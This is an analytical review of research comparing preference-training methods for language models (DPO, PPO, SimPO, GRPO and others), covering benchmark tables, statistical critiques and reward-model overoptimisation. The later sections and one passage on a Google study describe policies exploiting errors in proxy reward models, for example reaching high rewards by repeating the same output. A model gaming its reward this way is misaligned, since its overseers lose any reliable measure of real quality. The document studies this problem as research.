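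### The same data through both algorithms

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, held more of the setup constant. Every run started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 2. For each of five datasets, they trained one model with DPO on the preference pairs. For PPO, they trained a 13B reward model on the same pairs and drew the prompts from the same dataset. The PPO runs therefore used no extra labels, though they also trained on answers the model generated during the run. To reduce costs, they cut the larger datasets to about 61,000 pairs each.

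They then ran 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The averages below weight the categories equally, and the last three columns show PPO's lead over DPO in the categories where the methods differed most.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | PPO's lead | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
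| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mean | | | +0.7 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO leads on all five datasets, which would be unlikely if the methods were equal, but the lead is small. An appendix lists another PPO run with the same setup as the UltraFeedback run in the table, and it averaged 61.7 instead of 62.2. If two nominally identical runs can differ by half a point, a lead of 0.1 or 0.3 on a single dataset is weak evidence that PPO is better there.

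Some of the category means also depend heavily on one dataset. PPO's advantage in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by volunteers who chat with two anonymous models. Training on these votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower than DPO on average. PPO's deficit in truthfulness is more widespread, but much of it comes from Nectar. Only its lead in coding appears on every dataset. This matches the direction of Xu and colleagues' results, though at a much smaller scale and without tests as the reward.

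Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to write out their reasoning step by step on math problems, even without examples to imitate. They suggest that this may explain PPO's gain in reasoning, which averaged 1.3 points. PPO models also scored an average of 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, although the two methods were level across the instruction-following category as a whole.

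The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets in the table, a spread about nine times the mean difference between DPO and PPO. Across all 14 datasets Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, the lowest average was 51.5, well below the 56.8 of the SFT model they started from. A developer using DPO on HH-RLHF could gain 0.1 points by switching to PPO, or 3.2 points by keeping DPO and switching the dataset to UltraFeedback.

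PPO took much longer to train than DPO for its small lead. A PPO run on UltraFeedback took about three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, plus ten hours to train the reward model, whereas DPO took nine hours. PPO spent more than 95% of its time generating answers. For a general assistant at this scale, the claim that DPO matches PPO was wrong by less than a point, and many developers would accept that loss to shorten training.

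It is harder to say whether the tuning favoured either side. Ivison and colleagues took their DPO settings from earlier successful models and checked them in pilot runs, and they tuned PPO's KL penalty. Their PPO normalised the advantages, but it used batches of 64 and a fixed reference model, so it lacked the other two changes that had helped Xu and colleagues. The two missing changes might have widened the gap, or they might have done very little, as in Xu and colleagues' own dialogue experiment.

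### Is it the algorithm or the data?

All these comparisons of plain DPO with PPO vary both the loss and whether the answers are freshly sampled from the model during training. To find out which matters, researchers have to vary one and hold the other constant.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss. They used neither DPO nor PPO but IPO, a relative of DPO that works equally well with old or new answers:

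$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \big(h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r) - m\big)^2$$

The two $h_\theta$ terms are the same as in the DPO loss. IPO pushes the difference between them towards a fixed margin $m$, so its loss is lowest at a finite gap rather than an infinite one. The offline runs trained on a fixed dataset. In the online runs, the policy generated two new answers to each prompt, and a preference model trained on that same dataset chose the better one.

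The policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model took the place of human raters, much as in Gao and colleagues' setup. On all four tasks (summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations), online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence. The gap was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tuning can't easily explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues used one fixed group of settings for the online runs and pooled the results of many settings for the offline ones.

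It is surprising that training on newly generated answers helped. In most reinforcement learning, online training adds information about the true reward. Here, a model that had learned from the offline comparisons produced every label in the online runs, so the runs added no new human judgments.

One possible reason, which Song and colleagues drew from theory, is that an online policy has better coverage, meaning it sees a wider range of answers. Tang and colleagues tested this by recording every pair from an online run. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online result, as expected. When they shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them, the coverage was identical, but the policy did little better than one trained on the original offline data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers only need to come from a policy close to the current one.

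One exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data brought the policy much nearer to the online result. Coverage also explained most of the gap when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain supervised training on the better of the two answers. With larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, those trained on the shuffled data caught up considerably on two of three tasks, while those trained on the original offline data caught up more slowly. The order of the data may therefore matter less for large models than the main experiment suggests.

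Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the answers of a fully trained online policy. These answers were much better than those in the original dataset, but a policy trained on them barely improved on the SFT model. Offline training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, the starting point for training. Excellent answers that the policy would almost never produce seem to teach it little about the answers it does produce.

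In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked when fresh answers are worth generating. They gave language models artificial goals based on length, so that the researchers always knew the true reward. They then varied how many answers PPO collected before it updated the policy. When PPO collects more answers at a time, more of its updates use answers from an earlier version of the policy.

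Fresher answers sped up learning and raised the true reward when the goal was to write as briefly as possible, which the starting model rarely did. They made almost no difference when the goal was to write answers of average length, which the starting model already did. Freshness mattered most when the preference data consisted mainly of very short answers unlike the starting model's own. In a more realistic test, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model in place of human judges, fresher answers again improved results for two simpler online algorithms.

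Tajwar and colleagues also made the opposite comparison, giving both DPO and PPO fresh answers, and PPO's advantage disappeared. Their online DPO trained on pairs of fresh answers ranked by a reward model. On the tasks with short answers, it learned faster than PPO and ended with a better policy, and it also beat offline DPO. On the average-length task, where the goal is very simple, all the methods were about equal. Tajwar and colleagues warn that online DPO won't always beat PPO.

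Together, the two studies attribute most of the gap between DPO and PPO to how far the training answers are from what the policy itself would generate. Some of Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. On APPS, DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from a 13B model without SFT, and 12.8% when SFT had first brought the model closer to the training programs. PPO, which trains on answers the policy generates, rose only from 13.8% to 15.1%. On SafeRLHF, additional SFT on safe answers raised DPO's safety rate from 55.4% to 71.8%, and repeated rounds with fresh answers raised it to 99.9%.

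Tang and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that offline methods inevitably perform worse, because a developer can keep replacing the dataset with new answers.

Iterated DPO's failure on programming problems is the main evidence that something else is involved. It did worse than SFT despite fresh answers and nearly perfect labels, but it also learned from different data than PPO did. On APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem for each round of DPO, and a pair needs one program that works and one that fails. When all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, which is the kind of distant example that DPO handles badly. PPO needed no substitute because it could learn from any program it wrote, and it generated new ones throughout training. Part of the gap on code may well come from the algorithm, but this experiment can't separate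 that part from the effect of the different data.

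## Large comparisons under common conditions, 2025 to 2026

The comparisons of 2023 and 2024 mostly covered a few algorithms. From 2025, researchers compared many algorithms using the same code, starting models and data. Their results bear on two claims from 2024: Xu and colleagues' conclusion that PPO wins in all cases, and the view that newer variants of DPO improve on the original. The new studies scored answers with AI judges, reward models or answer keys, so none shows directly which method's answers people prefer.

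### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, comes mainly from Google and tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. Each run started from a version of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on the task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering the prompts in HH-RLHF. For each algorithm, the researchers tried three learning rates, three weights for the KL penalty and three values of a setting specific to that algorithm.

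Several of the methods compared are simpler than PPO. REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, changes the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. A common refinement first subtracts a baseline, the expected reward for that prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need PPO's value function. In best-of-n cloning, the policy learns to imitate the best of $n$ answers.

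The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge.

| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

PPO improved on the SFT model but trailed DPO by 11 points on summaries and 10 on dialogue. With 200 prompts per comparison, each gap is a little more than twice its standard error. Spangher and colleagues list IPO and best-of-n among the consistent top performers, but in dialogue IPO barely beat the SFT model and PPO scored slightly above both.

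The version of DPO in this table used new preferences collected during training, whereas Rafailov and colleagues tested the offline version. The result therefore supports Tajwar and colleagues' finding that DPO with newly generated answers can do better than PPO, but it is not evidence about offline DPO.

Spangher and colleagues put their judge's accuracy at only 70%. If the judge picked the worse answer at random in 30% of comparisons, a true gap of 25 points would show up as 10, and no model could be expected to win more than 70% of the time. Random errors would hide differences between algorithms rather than create them. Shared biases are a bigger worry because the judge and the reward model used in training both come from the Gemma family, so an algorithm that exploits the reward model's weaknesses might also score well with the judge. Some policies did exploit those weaknesses, getting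 high rewards while producing the same output over and over.

It is also unclear how good this PPO was. The only PPO-specific setting varied in the search was the sampling temperature. The search did not vary the normalised advantages, larger batches or moving reference model that Xu and colleagues had used to improve PPO. Xu and colleagues' PPO also beat SFT on introductory programming problems only at 13 billion parameters and above. The Google result is good evidence against the claim that PPO always wins, but weak evidence that PPO is generally worse.

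### How often to refresh the answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, directly compared offline DPO, online DPO and several settings in between. Their training system at Meta keeps two copies of the policy, one that generates answers and one that is trained on them. The system copies the latest trained weights to the generating copy after every step in online training and every 5, 10 or 100 steps in "semi-online" training. It never does so in offline training, so all the answers come from the starting model.

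All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked each answer against a known solution, and each preference pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random. For chat, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and each pair consisted of the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. GRPO used scores from the same program and reward model without forming pairs.

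The mathematics columns below give the percentage of problems solved. The chat columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical questions. Both chat benchmarks have results from two different judges.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 Turbo) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4 Turbo) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
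|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

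Going from offline to online DPO added 5 points on Math500 and between 23 and 30 on AlpacaEval 2. The model also generated the offline answers itself, so the gap comes from those answers going out of date as the policy changes, not from data written by another model. On mathematics, updating the weights used to generate answers every 100 steps worked as well as updating them at every step, so developers can generate answers for many steps in parallel without waiting for new weights.

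Neither online DPO nor GRPO is clearly better. They score within a point of each other on both mathematics tests. Online DPO leads on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard it leads by 5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and trails by 4 with GPT-4o. The reported errors on mathematics reflect variation from sampling answers repeatedly, not from repeating the training, so differences this small could easily change in a second training run. The comparison also doesn't test PPO itself, since GRPO is a related but different method.

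These results make it seem less likely that the DPO loss itself caused iterated DPO to fail on Xu and colleagues' programming problems. The mathematics labels also came from an automatic check, and DPO performed well. One difference between the studies is how they handled prompts for which all the model's answers were wrong. Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset, while Lanchantin and colleagues skipped the prompt, as they did when all the answers were right. For these two reasons, they skipped roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch. The solutions taken from the dataset are now the more likely cause of the failure, though the two studies used different tasks and different models.

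Lanchantin and colleagues often saw online DPO training diverge suddenly, and reduced this by raising a small constant in the optimiser. On mathematics, the answers could shrink to almost nothing unless they updated the reference model as well as the model generating the answers. In chat, training was unstable when they updated the generating model only every 100 steps. Chat answers also grew longer because the reward model favoured length, so they chose the final chat models by a length-adjusted reward.

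### SimPO and its replication

The case for newer DPO variants rests largely on SimPO, a length-normalised loss. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO, training from four starting points. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
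| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO won all eight comparisons, by up to 7.5 points. Without length normalisation, its AlpacaEval 2 score on the Mistral base model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's. Training Gemma 2 9B with SimPO raised it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, but this result compares SimPO with the starting model, not with DPO.

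The other seven methods in the same experiments did much worse than SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, only R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, ever beat DPO, and by at most 2.3 points. More of them beat DPO on Arena-Hard, which had no length correction, and one of these, CPO, wrote answers about 50% longer than SimPO's. Meng and colleagues noted that many variants had no advantage over standard DPO, so even the 2024 evidence favoured SimPO rather than variants in general.

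*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) independently repeated the comparison with more systematic tuning, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each of eight methods. Its Llama 3.1 8B experiment used the same SFT and preference datasets as Meng and colleagues' experiment on the Llama 3 base model. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 19.0, IPO 19.1, ORPO 20.9 and SimPO 21.5.

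SimPO still came first, but its lead over DPO fell from 7.5 points in the earlier experiment to 2.5, small enough to be chance. DPO scored about 3 points higher than before and SimPO about 2 points lower. The two experiments used different versions of Llama, so tuning may not explain the whole change. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with the reference summaries. Gorbatovski and colleagues concluded that, once tuned, the variants perform similarly to DPO or worse.

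They did find that it mattered whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Pointwise losses raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately, regardless of the gap. On the 8B model, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones, which scored between 13.5 and 17.3 on Arena-Hard. If the ranking were random, the pairwise methods would take the top four places with a probability of 1/70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to choose four methods from eight. On the 3B model, the difference was mostly too small to detect.

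Separating SFT from preference training had a larger effect. As designed, ORPO combines the two in one stage, and it had a win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When Gorbatovski and colleagues did SFT first and then trained on ORPO's preference term alone, the win rate rose to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO.

Tests on other tasks have not produced a consistent winner. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a re-run of several variants in Meng and colleagues' setup, in which ORPO led on mathematics and instruction following when training started from base models, but not from instruct models. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) reports that some variants scored above DPO in emotional-support conversations. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*,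 found that DPO was more stable and performed better than the variants at generating text in a particular user's style.

### Twenty losses and one threshold

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants in OXRL, a software framework in which offline methods differ only in their loss. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model five times with each loss. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and the score was the share of 1,319 test problems solved.

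The table shows some of the results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the variant and DPO were really equally good.

| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
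| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The usual significance threshold of p < 0.05 is too lenient for 19 comparisons. If all the variants were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$ and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is about five times the corrected threshold. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO after the correction, and it performed worse.

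None of the variants beat DPO significantly, but the study could have missed real differences. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across its five runs, so a variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of more than 6 points to be significantly better. That rules out Li's figure of 80% power to detect one-point differences. A real advantage of 4 points, as large as many of those reported for SimPO on chat, would usually have gone undetected.

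SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li used one learning rate for every method and describes the variants' other settings as published defaults, but lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the average log-probability per token must be 5 higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one to reach the target margin, which means the chosen answer's tokens must be about 150 times as probable on average. With $\beta=2$ and the same $\gamma$, they need to be only about 1.3 times as probable.

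The number of independent runs is also uncertain. After the main experiments, Li discovered that the software had not passed the random seed to the component that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds saw the data in the same order and produced identical models. After fixing this, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. Their ranking held, but SimPO's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 38.7% and the range across DPO, IPO and KTO grew from 1.2 points to 3.2. In the summary, Li still gives the effect of the loss as about one point. For the 20-loss comparison, Li reports in an appendix that 12 losses ended with identical values in all five runs. This is hard to reconcile with the varying accuracies Li reports for each of the 12.

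### A ranking that changed between 3B and 7B

Li also found that the order of the methods reversed with model size. SFT did best and SimPO worst at 3 billion parameters, and the opposite was true at 7 billion. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Li repeated the 3B runs with LoRA and got almost the same results, so LoRA alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

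Answer format explains a good part of this result. The main, strict scores count an answer only if it appears in the required format, while a second, flexible score accepts other formats. The 3B column in the table comes from the original runs, before Li fixed the seeds.

| Training | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
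| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The untrained 3B model solved most of the problems but rarely wrote its answers in the required format. By the flexible score, all three methods made it much worse. At 7B, DPO ranks first by the flexible score, and SimPO is only just ahead of SFT. SFT still loses the lead it had at 3B, but SimPO no longer goes from last to first.

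Both rankings rest on few runs. After the seed fix, the 3B results come from one or two runs per method, and DPO's two runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. The 7B results are in effect single runs, because the repeats gave identical scores. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B under strict scoring is within the sampling error of a test with 1,319 problems. The experiment gives good reason not to extrapolate from small models, but it can't establish which method is best at 7B.

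School mathematics is also a poor substitute for human preferences. At 1.5B parameters, the methods differed by 19 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on the harder MATH problems, less than the sampling error. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat prompts, online DPO even lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0% while raising the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, from 32.0% to 62.8%. Li's comparison therefore doesn't show whether the variants differ in conversation, which is what most of them were designed for.

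Li's results agree with the earlier evidence on fresh answers. At 1.5B parameters, a model trained with a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for offline DPO. Li did not include PPO in this comparison.

### How much tuning DPO needs

Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO matched PPO with virtually no tuning. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested how much DPO's two main settings, the learning rate and $\beta$, affect the result. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and evaluated them on four chat benchmarks and seven tests with fixed answers.

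On the 4B model, the best and worst combinations of four learning rates and four values of $\beta$ differed by 295 Elo points, enough for the best to win about 85% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points (a 73% win rate), and the worst settings scored below the SFT model. Each combination had a single training run, so some of the range is luck, but the range is so wide that luck probably doesn't explain most of it.

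Good settings for one model or dataset were often bad for another. Mahadik and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings at every model size. On chat, the combinations ranked similarly at 0.6B and 1.7B, and similarly at 4B, 8B and 14B, but the rankings at the two smaller sizes were negatively correlated with those at the three larger ones. When the researchers replaced the preference dataset with UltraFeedback, the best combination at 8B and 14B became the worst of the nine.

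Loss on held-out preference pairs was an unreliable guide for choosing settings. The combination of settings with the lowest loss gave chat results that were, on average, more than halfway from the best to the worst. Comparing combinations after about 30% of training worked better, as their ranking at that point correlated with the final one at between 0.63 and 0.90. The best setting also depends on the goal. At 4B, the learning rate that did best on the chat benchmarks was one fifth of the one that did best on the fixed-answer tests.

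The "virtually no tuning" claim fairly described Rafailov and colleagues' own runs, but it is bad advice for developers using DPO on a new model or dataset. Mahadik and colleagues did not test PPO, which may need even more tuning, so DPO could still be easier to tune than PPO. Their results also weaken comparisons that use the same learning rate for every loss, as Li's did.

Comparisons of datasets have the same problem. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on each of five public preference datasets, using the same training settings. The model's average score across 14 benchmarks ranged from 50.2 to 54.0, compared with 50.1 before DPO. Like Ivison and colleagues' results, this suggests that data matters more than the choice of algorithm, but some of the datasets might have produced higher scores with a different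 learning rate.

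## Experiments with a simulated human: optimising a reward model too hard

Gao and colleagues found an overoptimisation curve in which true quality rises and then falls. Later experiments support this pattern much better than they support two other claims based on the curve, that one formula describes it in general and that the formula's constants carry over from one system to another.

### A large reward model in place of people

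Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model, because tracing the curve with human judgments would have been very expensive. A policy generated 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The researchers always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one, so the labels had no noise. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that tested the penalty's effect.

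One test question is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and it had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34). The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Few people would rank the pothole answer above the sponge, so the gold model is itself an imperfect substitute for a person. Scores on single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

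### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. They found that different formulas fitted best-of-n and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The constant $\alpha$ controls the rise, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the curve bends down. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. In the best-of-n formula, $R$ peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, $R$ peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

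For best-of-16, the KL divergence is $\ln 16 - 15/16$, about 1.84, so $d$ is about 1.35. With illustrative values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the gain is $1.35 \times (1 - 0.25 \times 1.35)$, or about 0.90. The table applies the same constants to other values of $n$.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
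| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first 16 answers. Going from 16 to 148 answers adds only 0.10, and at 60,000 a third of the peak gain has been lost.

The best-of-n formula passed a demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the result of a new experiment with $n$ up to 60,000 well. They fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the early part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose its form.

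For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ could stay the same for all proxies while $\beta$ fell as they grew, so policies trained against larger proxies could move further from the initial policy before their gold reward declined.

The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right near the start, and the alternatives that avoided this problem extrapolated worse or needed another constant. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The constants changed less regularly with the amount of training data than with the proxy's size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Gao and colleagues left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because they were also hardly better than guessing.

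KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping training earlier, at least with the PPO settings they used.

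### The same hump in DPO

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether DPO also has this problem, even though it trains no separate reward model. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related loss called SLiC. For each combination of model size and loss, they tried seven weights of the KL constraint, so that some policies could move much further from the reference model than others. In place of the gold reward, they used the win rate against the dataset's own summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

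With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak KL constraint did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The policy can exploit errors in DPO's implied reward, as it can with a separate reward model.

The size of the hump varied a lot. Performance began to decline almost immediately for the 1-billion-parameter models, but showed little or no decline for the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO. IPO aims for a finite margin, so training pushes the policy less to keep moving away from the reference model.

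The evidence for the formula is weaker than the evidence for the hump. Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to the win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's formula, and Gao's best-of-n formula is a quadratic curve in $d$. The DPO results therefore support using $d$ on the horizontal axis but don't show which of the two formulas is better. Neither formula can describe win rates at every value of $d$, because both eventually fall without limit and a win rate can't go below 0%.

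### Can several reward models prevent it?

If a policy exploits one reward model's mistakes, combining several models might help, as long as they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using open models in a setup close to Gao's. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the main proxies had 44 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In some runs they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, because people comparing the same two answers often disagree.

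They trained five proxies on the same data, with different random starting values for the final layer and a different order of examples. They then combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. For example, suppose one answer gets scores of 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and 6.0, and another gets 2.5 from all five proxies. The first answer has the higher mean, 2.8 to 2.5, because of a single outlier. The second answer scores higher under the other two methods, by 2.5 to 1.9 using the lowest score and by 2.5 to 1.5 using a variance penalty with a weight of 0.5.

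With single proxies, Coste and colleagues saw the usual rise and then fall in gold reward. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, using the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty eliminated the decline. Using the mean prevented it with clean labels but not with noisy ones. Compared with single proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

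PPO was harder to control. The two cautious methods reduced the decline on their own, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). Eliminating the decline with a single proxy took a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained their reward models for summaries and helpful dialogue on human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels. They also tested a kind of ensemble that takes more compute to train. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs, but two from different pretraining runs chose a different best-of-16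 answer more than half the time.

Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best. In best-of-64 summarisation with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate over the SFT model was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from several. The judge was a larger model trained on the same comparisons, so it probably shared some of the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also judged outputs with Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, and found more cases in which RLHF lowered the win rate.

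All members of an ensemble shared the remaining failures. After RLHF for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual consistency instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers. Far from the training data, all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction, so they agreed on bad answers and a penalty for disagreement had no effect.

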